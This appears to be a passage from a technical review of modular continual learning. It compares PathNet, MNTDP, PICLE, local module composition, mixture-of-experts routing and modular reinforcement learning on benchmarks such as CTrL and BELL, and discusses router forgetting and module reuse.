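Saved copies easily beat progressive networks on both Atari games and equalled CompoNet on one of them. On the robot arm, the results vary too much to tell the three methods apart. When the tasks are variants of one game, starting from the last network's weights can transfer as much as an elaborate set of connections.

### Evolving paths through a fixed pool

PathNet (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) avoids growth by starting with all the modules it will ever have. The Atari version has four layers of ten modules. A path uses up to four modules in each layer and sums their outputs.

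PathNet starts with 64 random paths. Gradient descent trains the modules on each path for ten games, and the path's total score becomes its fitness. PathNet then compares the path with 20 others chosen at random and, if any scored higher, replaces it with a slightly mutated copy of the best one. Evolution thus selects which modules gradient descent trains. At the end of the first task, PathNet freezes the best path, resets every other module to random weights and evolves new paths for the second task.

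On Atari games, PathNet's average score during training was 1.33 times that of a network trained from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning. On three maze games the ratios were 1.26 and 1.00. Both comparisons favour PathNet more than they should:

- On the mazes, one of the six pairs of games had a ratio of 2.95. Without that pair, PathNet averages 0.93, slower than learning from scratch, and fine-tuning averages 0.98.
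- On Atari, the figures come from the best run of a search over settings. PathNet had 243 settings to choose from and the controls had 45.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reuse. On pairs of digit tasks, PathNet learned both tasks in 167 generations, compared with 195 for separate networks and 229 for fine-tuning. But the speed-up did not correlate with the number of modules the two paths shared. Fernando and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution finds the right amount of sharing for each pair. Evolving paths might instead help by itself, since PathNet also learned two of the three maze games faster than the control with no earlier task to draw on.

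All these experiments stop after two tasks. With ten modules per layer and four per path, two paths that share no modules leave only two free modules in each layer for a third task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that PathNet does not specify what should happen when the pool of modules is full.

### Cutting the search to a handful of paths

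Veniat and colleagues combined a growing set of modules with a much narrower search. Their system, MNTDP (modular networks with task-driven priors), uses one module per layer for each task. When a task arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. It creates a new module with random weights at every layer.
2. It passes the new task's data through each old network and takes the features just before the output layer. It then classifies each example by its five nearest neighbours in those features. The past task whose features give the highest accuracy counts as the most similar.
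3. It considers only paths that keep the lower modules of that task's network and put new modules above them.
4. It trains the new modules on each path, keeps the path with the best validation accuracy and stores whichever new modules that path uses.

Suppose a network has three layers. Task 1 uses modules A1, A2 and A3, and task 2 uses A1, B2 and B3. Task 3 brings new modules C1, C2 and C3, and task 2 turns out to be the most similar. The candidates, with invented validation accuracies, are:

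| Path | Modules to train | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B2, B3 | none | 70% |
| A1, B2, C3 | C3 | 81% |
| A1, C2, C3 | C2 and C3 | 79% |
| C1, C2, C3 | all three | 64% |

MNTDP keeps the second path and adds only C3 to its store. A full search would cover 18 paths, with two choices at the first layer and three at each of the other two.

With N modules at each of L layers, there are N^L paths, and N can be as large as the number of tasks T. For seven layers and 100 tasks, that is up to 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, paths, each of which would need its own training run. Forbidding an old module above a new one removes many of them, but the ℓ reused lower layers could still mix modules from different tasks in N^ℓ ways. Restricting those layers to modules from one past task leaves only the number of layers to choose. In the experiments with seven modules, this meant seven candidates per task, however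 many tasks had come before. Only the nearest-neighbour comparison still grows with the number of tasks, and it involves no training.

The similarity test is essential for sharing modules. When Veniat and colleagues picked a past task at random instead, the system shared none.

The method has two versions. The exhaustive version trains a separate copy of the new modules for every candidate path. The sampling version shares the new modules among the candidates and uses reinforcement learning to learn which path to favour. It takes far less computation.

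### What each CTrL stream isolates

To test more than forgetting, Veniat and colleagues built a benchmark called CTrL (continual transfer learning) from seven image collections. It has five short task sequences, called streams, in which the relation between the first and last tasks is known. The tasks in between come from other collections and have 400 training images each.

| Stream | Last task | Training images, first and last task | What it tests |
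|---|---|---|---|
| S⁻ | the first task again | 4,000 and 400 | direct reuse |
| S⁺ | the first task again | 400 and 4,000 | updating old knowledge |
| S-in | the first task's digits on a new background colour | 4,000 and 50 | a change of input |
| S-out | the first task with its class labels shuffled | 4,000 and 400 | a change of output |
| S-pl | unrelated to any earlier task | 400 and 4,000 | ability to keep learning |

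A sixth stream has 100 tasks, each with five classes from one collection and either 25 training images or several thousand. Tasks with only 25 images make up half of the first 33, three quarters of the next 33 and all of the last 34, so a learner has to transfer more as the stream goes on.

### Accuracy, memory and computation

The first three columns of results below are averages over the five short streams, and the last three are for the 100 tasks. Accuracy is in per cent, memory in megabytes and computation in trillions of operations. Memory includes everything the learner must keep to continue.

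| Learner | Accuracy | Memory | Computation | Accuracy, 100 tasks | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 58 | 14.1 | 308 | 57 | 244 | 3,542 |
| Progressive networks | 57 | 48.2 | 1,459 | | | |
| One network, EWC | 43 | 7.3 | 310 | 27 | 7.4 | 3,883 |
| One network, replay | 44 | 13.1 | 604 | | | |
| MNTDP, sampling | 59 | 11.7 | 363 | 68 | 159 | 5,438 |
| MNTDP, exhaustive | 64 | 11.6 | 1,512 | 75 | 102 | 26,067 |

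On the short streams, exhaustive MNTDP beat independent models by 6 points with somewhat less memory, but it used about five times as much computation. On the long stream of 100 tasks, it led by 18 points and used 42% of the memory, but more than seven times as much computation. Despite the extra computation, training took about as long as it did for independent models because a GPU can train all seven candidates in parallel.

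The long stream suits a method that transfers knowledge between tasks, because about three quarters of its tasks have only 25 training images, too few for a separate network to learn much. The 18 points therefore measure how much reuse helps when data is scarce.

Accuracy on the last task of each short stream shows where the gains came from. The two right-hand columns give the accuracy of a network that is frozen after the first task and learns either a new output layer or a new input layer for each later task.

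| Stream | Independent | Progressive | MNTDP, exhaustive | New output layer only | New input layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S⁻ | 36 | 65 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| S⁺ | 71 | 54 | 72 | 43 | 37 |
| S-in | 60 | 70 | 62 | 39 | 95 |
| S-out | 37 | 62 | 70 | 70 | 25 |
| S-pl | 71 | 56 | 70 | 29 | 27 |

By reusing the first task's modules, MNTDP reached nearly twice the accuracy of an independent model on S⁻ and S-out. It matched independent models on S⁺ and S-pl, where reuse could help little. The fixed strategies in the last two columns match MNTDP only on streams that suit them.

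Progressive networks did 15 points worse than independent models on S-pl. Veniat and colleagues blame interference, since every new layer receives input from every old one even when none of it is relevant. Freezing protects old tasks, but unhelpful old features can still interfere with a new one. Choosing a path has the advantage that old modules can be left out.

MNTDP also had a higher average than independent models on S-pl, 62% against 59%, although it gained nothing on the last task. The gain must have come from the earlier tasks, which have few images and are supposedly unrelated. Either those tasks share some useful low-level features, or picking the best of seven trained candidates helps by itself.

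### When the search excludes the right path

On S-in, only the background colour of the digits changes, so it makes sense to replace the input layer and keep everything above it. That path reached 95%, but MNTDP's search excludes it because it never puts an old module on top of a new one. MNTDP reached 62%, hardly better than the 60% of a network trained from scratch on 50 images.

The other failure occurred on two standard benchmarks, where MNTDP shared no modules between tasks and so became a set of independent models. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 83% accuracy with 24.3 megabytes, compared with 82% and 24.4 megabytes for independent models. On Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently, both reached 98% with 71.8 megabytes. The search used about five times as much computation as independent models on the first benchmark and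 six times as much on the second, with almost no improvement in accuracy or memory.

Veniat and colleagues explain that these tasks are distinct and have plenty of data, so sharing helps little. This explanation fits CIFAR-100, where Mendez and Eaton's networks also added a module for nearly every task. It is less convincing for Permuted MNIST, where a frozen network with a new input layer for each task also reached 98%, with half the memory. The upper layers were reusable, but the search had again excluded the path that reused them.

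### Widening the search with a probabilistic model

*A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduces PICLE, a system designed to search more kinds of path without training many more networks. Before training anything, PICLE estimates how well a combination of old modules will work, using a different estimate for each of two kinds of path.

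The first kind keeps old modules in the lower layers, as MNTDP does, but the modules may come from different tasks. For each stored module, PICLE randomly projects the inputs the module received during training onto a few dimensions and keeps a Gaussian distribution fitted to them. A module probably suits a new task if the task's data, after passing through the modules already chosen for the layers below, resembles those inputs.

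PICLE builds the path from the bottom up. At each layer it picks the module m with the highest value of

p(m) · p(h | m)

where h is the data arriving at that layer, p(h | m) is its probability under the stored description of m's inputs, and p(m) favours modules that achieved high accuracy on their original task. After adding each module, it trains one network with that lower part and new modules above. With L layers, this takes L training runs, regardless of how many modules are in store.

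The second kind of path puts old modules on top of new ones. The first estimate cannot work here, because the data that reaches the old modules depends on untrained lower modules. PICLE instead gives the old upper parts the same stored inputs and measures how far their outputs differ. It assumes that upper parts that compute similar functions will perform similarly on the new task. After trying one, it can use a Gaussian process, a standard way of predicting a function from a few measured points, to predict how well the others will perform and choose which to try next. The number of trials has a fixed limit. To keep the search small, PICLE searches only among upper parts that some earlier task used as a unit.

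It also trains a completely new network in case nothing old is useful, and then keeps the best of everything it tried.

Valkov and colleagues reran CTrL with five modules per network. On S-in, PICLE's accuracy on the last task was 16.3 points above that of a separate network, while MNTDP's was 0.6 points below. A version of PICLE limited to reusing lower layers gained only 1.4 points, which confirms that the excluded paths had been the problem. Ostapenko and colleagues' local module composition gained 17.4 points, slightly more than the full version of PICLE. On the other four short streams, PICLE and MNTDP performed almost identically. On the 100 tasks, PICLE reached 69.7%, MNTDP 65.6% and separate networks 55.0%.

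Valkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, BELL. In each task, a network receives a pair of images and has to recognise what each one contains, then apply a rule to the pair, such as whether both show a digit below 5. With eight modules per network and six tasks, there are up to 6⁸ paths, or about 1.7 million. The table gives the gain on the last task over a separate network, in percentage points. HOUDINI is an older system that searches paths exhaustively.

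| Last task in the BELL stream | HOUDINI | MNTDP | PICLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of image and known rule, from two different tasks, few examples | 4.5 | 11.4 | 46.1 |
| Known rule, new kind of image | 11.0 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| Known rule, different input format | 30.3 | 0.0 | 23.7 |

The first row is the clearest case of recombination. MNTDP found the right modules for recognising the images, but it could not attach the rule from another task's network. PICLE could, and it needed only a few examples because it mostly had to choose a path rather than train one. In the third row, the new format left only 216 possible paths, and the exhaustive search did best. PICLE's estimates are therefore most useful when there are too many paths to try them all.

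BELL comes from the same team as PICLE and was designed around the kinds of transfer PICLE aims at, so the 4-point lead on CTrL's 100 tasks is the more independent result. The lead was similar on a BELL stream of 60 tasks, where PICLE beat separate networks by 12.3 points, compared with 8.8 for MNTDP and 7.4 for the version limited to lower layers.

### Old tasks that cannot improve

PICLE does not improve on old tasks as it learns new ones. No modular method in Valkov and colleagues' comparison showed any backward transfer. In the S⁺ stream, MNTDP reached 37% on the first task with 400 images, then 72% when the same task returned with 4,000 images. It kept both solutions, so giving it the first task's label would still select the 37% network.

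Backward transfer, in which training on a later task improves performance on an earlier one, requires shared parts that keep changing. Most continual learning methods rarely show it. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) reports it in a network whose tasks have stages in common. When training moved to a second task before the network had mastered the first, errors on the first task kept falling.

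Some newer systems give up strict freezing in exchange for slower growth. Gambella and Roveri's *SEAL* (2025) searches jointly for the network's design and a policy on when to expand it. After each expansion, it uses distillation, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs but preserves the old behaviour only approximately. *HERCULES* (2026), which reviews such searches, describes Learn-to-Grow, a method that decides at every layer whether to reuse the old layer, adapt it with a small add-on or create a new one, within a limit on total size. *Achieving Deep Continual Learning via Evolution* (2025) uses evolution, as PathNet did, but starts each task with the whole population of network designs that evolved for the previous one.

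Meinert and colleagues consider MNTDP direct evidence that reuse can reduce the parameters and computation each new task needs. They note that it depends on labels during training and testing, and that it changes its structure only when someone announces a new task. None of the systems they review can determine from its own experience when to add capacity, when to compress it and what to give up as it nears a fixed limit. A store of frozen modules cannot give anything up, so when the tasks stop resembling each other, it has to keep growing or stop learning.

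## Choosing modules without being told the task

A network can forget old tasks even when its modules are frozen. Some methods, such as MNTDP, need the task label to retrieve a task's path. Without a label, a router has to choose modules from the input alone. If one router serves every task, training it on a new task can change which modules it chooses for old tasks. Inputs from those tasks then pass through the wrong mixture of modules.

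### One gate per task or one gate for all

Ostapenko and colleagues measured this damage on the short CTrL streams, using two versions of soft gating with frozen modules. On S⁻, the stream in which the first task returns at the end, the version with one gate per task finished at 63.6% accuracy with no forgetting. The version with a single shared gate finished at 29.5%, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 35 points on average.

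Both versions used the task label to select the output layer, so they differed only in the gate. Forward accuracy with the shared gate was about 59%, inferred from the figures. The shared-gate version learned new tasks nearly as well as the version with private gates, then lost most of that accuracy as training continued.

The pattern was the same on all five streams. These are the final accuracies, in per cent:

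| Learner | S⁻ | S⁺ | S-in | S-out | S-pl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gating, one gate per task | 63.6 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Soft gating, one shared gate | 29.5 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 19.4 |
| Independent models | 62.7 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| One network, plain fine-tuning | 47.5 | 31.4 | 39.7 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

The shared gate did worse than plain fine-tuning of a single network. Freezing the modules did not help while the gate that combined them kept changing.

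Private gates prevented forgetting but performed almost the same as independent models on average, at 63.3% compared with 63.2%. They did better on three of the five streams and worse on two. They used fewer modules, about 85 over the five streams compared with 116, although this count leaves out the gates. The performance gains came where the first task's images returned. On the last task of S⁻, for example, private gates reached 49.1% and an independent model 41.8%.

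The system differs from Mendez and Eaton's original, which also had a gate for each task. Ostapenko and colleagues gave each layer its own modules, left out the initial training on four tasks and used MNTDP's rule for adding modules. The result is therefore more about soft gating in general than about the original system.

A small example shows how a router can stop choosing the right module for an old task. Suppose a layer has two frozen modules, and the router scores module 1 as ux + b and module 2 as 0. Task A's inputs are all x = 1 and need module 1, while task B's inputs are all x = 2 and need module 2.

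| | u | b | Weight on module 1 for task A | Weight on module 2 for task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| After training on B | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| A router that suits both | −4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At x = 2, a change in u affects the score twice as much as a change in b, so gradient descent on task B moves u twice as far. It stops at u = −1 and b = 0, where most of task A's input goes to the wrong module. A router that suits both tasks exists, but gradient descent on B's data alone does not reach it.

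### Scoring each module by how familiar the input looks

Ostapenko and colleagues propose local module composition (LMC), which gives each module a small decoder instead of using a shared router. The decoder reconstructs the module's input from its output. It trains only on the inputs its module trains on, so its error is usually low for similar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones.

If h is the input to a layer and ĥₘ is the reconstruction by module m's decoder, the layer computes

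eₘ = ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

wₘ = (1/eₘ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ)

output = Σₘ wₘ · fₘ(h)

where fₘ is the module itself. The second line follows from taking −log eₘ as the module's score and applying a softmax. If two modules have errors of 0.1 and 0.4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

When a task ends, LMC freezes its modules and their decoders, so later training cannot change an old module's score for a given input. The module's weight can still change, because the weights at each layer must sum to one and a new module may also reconstruct old inputs well.

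LMC has a separate output layer for each task. When it has no task label, it scores these layers for familiarity too and uses only the one with the highest score.

LMC can also shift each input's weights towards its batch's average, on the assumption that inputs arriving together belong to the same task. This supplies some of the information that a task label would. In a later test with batches that mixed several image styles, a network with replay did better than LMC, and Ostapenko and colleagues suspect that this adjustment was the reason.

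### Adding a module and fitting it to the layers above

LMC uses the same scores to decide when to expand. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each module's score and measures how many standard deviations a new batch's score lies from the mean. If the distance exceeds a threshold for every module in a layer, LMC adds a new one to that layer.

Suppose a module's score averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new batch scores 1.5. That score is four standard deviations below the mean, so with a threshold of three the batch counts as unfamiliar. A higher threshold leads to fewer modules and lower accuracy. Unlike the 5% rule in Mendez and Eaton's procedure, this test does not check whether a new module would improve accuracy.

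A new module near the network's input may produce outputs unlike those the frozen modules above it were trained on. LMC therefore begins with a projection phase, which trains the new module to reduce the reconstruction errors of the modules above it, usually along with the task loss. The network cannot add another module during this phase.

For example, suppose a network has been trained on white digits on a black background and is then given digits on a red background. The new images register as unfamiliar at the first layer, so the network adds a module there. The projection phase trains that module until its output resembles what the second layer received for the black-background images. The old modules in the upper layers can then process the new images. If their input still registers as unfamiliar when the phase ends, the network can add modules in those layers too.

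### Results on the short streams

These are the final accuracies on CTrL with and without task labels, in per cent:

| Learner | S⁻ | S⁺ | S-in | S-out | S-pl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTDP, with labels | 66.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| MNTDP, without labels | 41.9 | 43.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 | 35.1 |
| LMC, labels for the output layer only | 66.6 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| LMC, without labels | 67.2 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 55.1 | 63.5 |
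| One network, replay, without labels | 60.4 | 65.3 | 58.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Without labels, MNTDP used the path whose prediction was most certain, which lowered its score by between 19 and 35 points. LMC without labels scored close to MNTDP with labels on four of the five streams. LMC's results varied considerably on some streams, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points on S⁺.

The exception is S-out, whose last task has the same kinds of images as the first but shuffled class labels. LMC sent the last task's images to the first task's output layer, as expected from its scores. No method that uses only the image can tell these tasks apart, so a task label is needed here.

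On S⁺, where the first task returns with ten times as many images, the lack of a task label helped. By the end, accuracy on earlier tasks had risen by an average of 2.3 points (standard deviation 1.6). Images from the first task now went to last-layer modules that had learned from the larger set. Frozen modules thus allow some backward transfer if the system can choose among them again, which MNTDP cannot do.

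The benefit of the projection phase is less clear on S-in, where only the background of the digits changes. With labels for the output layer, LMC reached 92.5% on the last task, compared with 76.9% for an independent model. But MNTDP reached 93.3% in the same experiment, although Veniat et al. and Valkov et al. both found that MNTDP gained almost nothing on this stream.

### Unseen combinations and merged networks

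A network can also use familiarity scores to select modules for tasks it never trained on. Ostapenko and colleagues made five tasks from pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, and trained the network on each pair in only one combination of digit colour and background colour. They then tested every pair in all five colour combinations, which gave 25 tasks, 20 of them new.

LMC was clearly more accurate on the new pairings than EWC or MNTDP. On the digits 0 and 1 with their colours swapped, MNTDP was 24% less accurate than LMC. MNTDP could only retrieve the path it had stored for those digits, which had been trained on different colours, while LMC could use modules from another task that matched the new colours. LMC did poorly without the projection phase.

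In another test, Ostapenko and colleagues merged two separately trained networks by putting their modules side by side at each layer, without further training. One network had learned from coloured digits with red backgrounds in 95% of the images, and the other from coloured digits with green backgrounds in 95%. Each had also learned two other tasks.

The merged network was more accurate than either original network on coloured digits with an equal mix of backgrounds. It used modules from the first network for red backgrounds and from the second for green ones. A shared gate could not do this without retraining, because it would have no scores for the other network's modules.

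Both tests probably overstate how well LMC would do on new data. Ostapenko and colleagues chose its settings using the test data, and they scaled the images of the unseen colour combinations with statistics from those combinations. The tests show that recombination is possible with favourable settings, but such settings may be much harder to find without access to the new tasks.

### Selection among many modules

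On CTrL's stream of 100 tasks, LMC finished at 63.9% accuracy with 32 modules, and MNTDP at 68.9% with 142. MNTDP used the task label to retrieve each task's whole path through the modules, while LMC used it only to choose the output layer. Both differences were smaller on 30 tasks, where LMC reached 62.4% with 50 modules and MNTDP reached 64.6% with 64.

Having few modules appears to help LMC's accuracy as well as its efficiency. In a run with other settings, LMC grew to 98 modules and its accuracy fell to about 61%. Extra modules would do no harm if the system always chose well, so the likely cause is that familiarity scores become less reliable when there are more modules to choose from. Ostapenko and colleagues also point out that the generative models behind such scores often assign high probability to unfamiliar inputs.

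Computation grows with the number of modules too, because a module has to process the input before its decoder can score it. LMC therefore runs every module at every layer, as soft gating does.

### A theory of experts that learn tasks in sequence

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a router and its experts mathematically. Each of the N tasks is a linear regression with its own correct weight vector. In every round, one task arrives at random with a small batch of data, so each task returns many times. One example in the batch contains a signal that identifies the task, and the rest are random noise.

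There are M experts, each a linear model that starts at zero. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The router gives every expert a score for the whole batch, adds a little random noise and picks the expert with the highest total.
2. That expert changes its weights by the smallest amount that fits the batch exactly. The other experts stay as they are.
3. Gradient descent updates the router with a loss that has two active parts. A locality term penalises sending the batch to an expert that had to change a lot, and a balancing term favours equal use of all experts.

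The locality term makes experts specialise. An expert that already fits a task changes little when trained on it, so the penalty is small and the router learns to send that task to the same expert again.

Each batch has s examples with d features, where s is smaller than d. One batch therefore fixes only part of the expert's error, and r = 1 − s/d is the share that remains. With 100 features and 50 examples, r is 0.5. While the router is still exploring, and with enough experts for the number of tasks, the expected forgetting after round t satisfies

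E[Fₜ] < 1/(t − 1) · Σ (r^L(τ) − r^L(t)) · (gap − size)

The sum runs over all earlier rounds τ. L(τ) is the number of batches that the expert chosen in round τ had received by then, and L(t) is the number it has received by now. "Gap" is the average squared distance between the weight vectors of two tasks, and "size" is the vectors' average squared length. This rearranges the bound that Li and colleagues prove.

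An old task is at risk of being forgotten when its expert has since trained on many other batches and the tasks differ greatly. If an expert had received one batch by round τ and has now received three in total, the first bracket is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If all tasks are the same, the gap is zero and the bound is negative, so further training improves the old task.

The exploration phase lasts about T₁ = M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. If there are more experts than tasks, each expert then settles on one task and stops changing. From that point,

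E[Fₜ] = (T₁ − 1)/(t − 1) · E[F at round T₁]

If forgetting is 0.5 after 101 rounds, it falls to 0.05 after 1,001, even though the system repairs none of the early damage. It adds no new damage, so the same total is averaged over ten times as many rounds.

### Why the router has to stop learning

Once the experts stop changing, the locality term is zero, but the balancing term keeps slowly pushing the router's scores towards each other. Li and colleagues prove that the difference between the scores of right and wrong experts eventually becomes too small to affect routing.

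Their bounds depend on a small number σ, a measure of how much the tasks differ. With σ = 0.01 and constant factors left out, the difference between the scores of experts for different tasks is at first about 0.03. The router's random noise is about 0.003, too small to change which expert it chooses. After about ten times as many rounds, the difference has shrunk to about 0.0003, so the noise determines which expert gets the task, and experts train on the wrong tasks and forget their own.

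The algorithm therefore stops updating the router permanently once the exploration phase is over and each expert has, in at least one round, scored close to the expert chosen in that round. This indicates that experts for the same task have reached similar scores, while those for different tasks still have very different scores. The noise then spreads each task evenly among its experts.

The theory also explains why adding experts can slow learning. The system needs more experts than tasks, on the order of N·ln(N) for N tasks, so that every task is likely to get one. Beyond that, doubling the number of experts brings no further benefit and doubles the length of the exploration phase, during which experts still train on mixed tasks.

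When there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert learns a group of similar tasks and keeps changing. Some error then remains because the router cannot distinguish tasks within a group, and adding experts does not remove this error.

In simulations with six tasks, forgetting first rose and then fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning. When the router kept learning, the errors oscillated widely. Twenty experts took longer to settle than ten and did no better. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks on CIFAR-10.

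### Assumptions that real networks break

The forgetting measure in this theory leaves out the kind of forgetting that Ostapenko and colleagues observed. For each earlier round, it uses the performance of the expert that the router chose at the time, even if the router would now choose another. A shared gate over frozen modules would therefore show no forgetting by this measure, although it lost about 35 points in the CTrL test. The theory accounts for router errors only insofar as they harm the experts' training.

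Freezing the router also works only if tasks return. In most continual learning experiments each task appears once, so no exploration phase can cover them all. If a new kind of task arrived after the router was frozen, the router could not learn where to send it. The number of experts is also fixed from the start, whereas LMC and most newer systems add them during training.

In addition, the theory's router reads the raw data and sends a whole batch to one expert. Routers in deep networks usually read the output of earlier layers. *GRIP* (2026), a study of how to remove knowledge from language models, points out that such a router's decisions can change even when its weights are frozen, because training the earlier layers changes its inputs.

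### Router forgetting in recent systems

In 2026, several groups reported router forgetting in large pretrained networks with small trainable experts. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2026) reports a test much like the comparison of shared and private gates. The system learned 100 image tasks of ten classes each and received no task labels at test time. It finished at 68.3% with a router for each task and at 44.0% with one shared router that grew with each task.

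The difference averaged about 12 points over the whole sequence and was 24 points at the end, so the damage seems to grow as tasks are added. Sharing a router may not explain all of the difference, because the version with a shared router also lacked the small classifiers that the full system uses to choose among its routers.

Those classifiers replace the task label. Each layer has one classifier per task, and the system uses the two routers whose classifiers are most certain about the input. When Lou and colleagues instead chose routers by reconstruction error, as LMC chooses modules, accuracy was 64.4%. Choosing by familiarity can therefore still work with 100 tasks, at least with the features of a pretrained network. Choosing by certainty worked much better here than it did for MNTDP, perhaps also because of the pretrained features.

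Adding an expert can change how the router weights the old experts on old inputs, even before the router's existing parameters change. Suppose two experts have scores of 2 and 0 for an old input, which a softmax converts to weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a new expert scores 3 on the same input, it gets a weight of 0.71, and the old experts' weights fall to 0.26 and 0.04.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, reduce this effect by training the router to keep its earlier expert weights for old classes and give new experts no weight on those classes. For each class, they store the mean and variance of the router's inputs rather than old images, and train the router on artificial inputs generated from these statistics. On ten tasks from the image collection ImageNet-R, this training raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6%.

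The gain is small compared with the 34-point gap between shared and private gates on S⁻, probably because the experts in Guo and colleagues' system only adjust the output of a frozen pretrained network. That network still provides useful features when the router chooses badly.

Replay can also protect a router. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a system that recognises human activities from wireless signals, with one specialist for each location. The system freezes each specialist after training it, then updates the router. The newest specialist is the correct choice for all the new data, so a router trained only on those data could learn to send every input to it. To prevent this, the system mixes in a small, balanced set of examples from earlier locations.

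A poor router does further harm when the experts keep changing. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that learned eight image-and-text tasks. They kept the experts from the first task fixed and replaced only the router with versions from later in training. Accuracy on the first task fell by just 0.8 to 2.1 points.

Yet when Xie and colleagues limited how much router updates could change the routing of earlier inputs, average final accuracy over all eight tasks rose from 50.6% to 61.3%. The two results are consistent if most of the harm is indirect. A router that drifts during training also sends new data to experts that old tasks need, and training on that data overwrites them. Protecting the experts as well raised accuracy to 65.9%.

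*PASs-MoE* (2026) uses the same principle as LMC. It weights each expert by the activity that an input produces inside that expert, instead of using a separate learned router. This change alone improved final performance over an ordinary learned router with the same number of expert parameters.

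## Robot control and world models built from modules

In most image experiments, researchers don't know in advance which skills two tasks share, so they can't easily tell whether a network has reused the right module. Simulated robot tasks make this easier, because researchers can build each task from a fixed list of parts, such as a robot arm, an object and an obstacle. A new task can then combine parts that the agent has already encountered in other tasks.

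*Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) adapted two-stage training to reinforcement learning. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, from the rewards it receives. Unlike an image classifier, which has its training data from the start, the agent has to collect its own data by acting, and at first it acts badly.

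### One module for each part of a task

The experiments used two families of tasks. The first has 64 tasks in a small grid world, where the agent has to reach a target of one of four colours, past a line of walls, floor tiles, food or lava. The agent also has one of four sets of controls, which swap the effects of some commands, so "turn right" may move it forward. The second has 48 tasks, in which one of four robot arms lifts one of four objects with a wall, a door frame or nothing in the way.

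The network has three depths with four modules at each, and each depth handles one part of the problem. For the robots, an obstacle module comes first, then an object module, then an arm module. Each task uses exactly one module at each depth, and this selection stays the same throughout the task.

Each module receives the previous module's output and only the sensor readings relevant to it. The object module, for example, gets the object's position but not the arm's joint angles. The designer therefore has to know which readings each module needs. When Mendez and colleagues instead passed the complete input through the chain, the network needed far more training tasks before its modules worked in new combinations.

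To check that the modules matched the parts of the tasks, the researchers trained a network on many grid tasks at once and specified which modules to use. The modules performed well in combinations the network had never trained on. Substituting the wrong colour module or the wrong controls module reduced performance almost to chance, while substituting the wrong obstacle module reduced it only slightly.

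### Searching, practising on a copy and updating offline

In the sequential experiments, the first four tasks each train their own set of modules. Every later task has three stages:

1. The agent tries every combination of the existing modules for ten episodes each, without changing them, and keeps the one with the highest average reward.
2. It copies the chosen modules and trains the copy by ordinary reinforcement learning, storing what it experiences.
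3. It updates the original modules from stored experience of the new task and of the earlier tasks that use the same modules.

The agent must change its modules to act well enough to collect useful data. It changes a copy so that failed exploration doesn't damage the shared modules.

Learning from stored experience has a difficulty of its own. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. If it receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, the usual target for this estimate is r plus the discounted value of the best next action. Offline, the network may badly overestimate an action it never tried, and no new experience will correct the error. Mendez and colleagues therefore used batch-constrained Q-learning, which for the grid tasks sets the target to

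r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ with π(a′ | s′) > τ

where γ discounts later rewards, π is a policy trained to imitate the stored behaviour, and τ is a minimum probability. Suppose the stored data show the agent turning left in s′, with an estimated value of 5, and never turning right, which the network wrongly values at 9. The ordinary rule would build the 9 into its target. The constrained rule ignores turning right and uses the 5.

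To get this protection, the agent stores 100,000 steps from each task, or 4.8 million by the end of the robot sequence. This takes much more storage than the 32 examples per task in the image experiments.

The search is practical only because the network is small. With four modules at each of three depths, there are 64 combinations, and testing them takes 640 episodes, or about 9% of the 3.6 million steps allowed for each robot task. With ten modules at each of six depths, there would be a million combinations and ten million episodes. Mendez and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network would need a way to narrow the search.

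### Learning speed and retention

They compared the agent with independent models and three monolithic learners. One used EWC, another (CLEAR) replayed old experience while learning each new task, and the third (Progress & Compress) learned each task in a temporary network and then transferred the result to a shared one. The monolithic learners had one advantage, which was that their input included a code for each task's parts, while the modular agent that searched for its structure received only the task's number.

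On the 64 grid tasks, the modular agent learned faster than independent models and used 86,350 parameters in total, compared with about 1.08 million for the independent models. It kept its performance on old tasks, and improved on them when it was given the correct structures. Progress & Compress learned quickly but forgot, and the other two methods learned much more slowly than independent models. Their networks had only 18,928 parameters, less than a quarter of the modular agent's, so size may explain part of their poor results.

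Two further tests separated the effect of the modules from that of the training procedure. Training the modular network with CLEAR improved on monolithic CLEAR but fell well short of the full method, so modules alone did not explain the full method's performance. In the grid world, adding the new offline update to Progress & Compress, whose shared network is monolithic, almost eliminated its forgetting, so the update could prevent most forgetting without modules.

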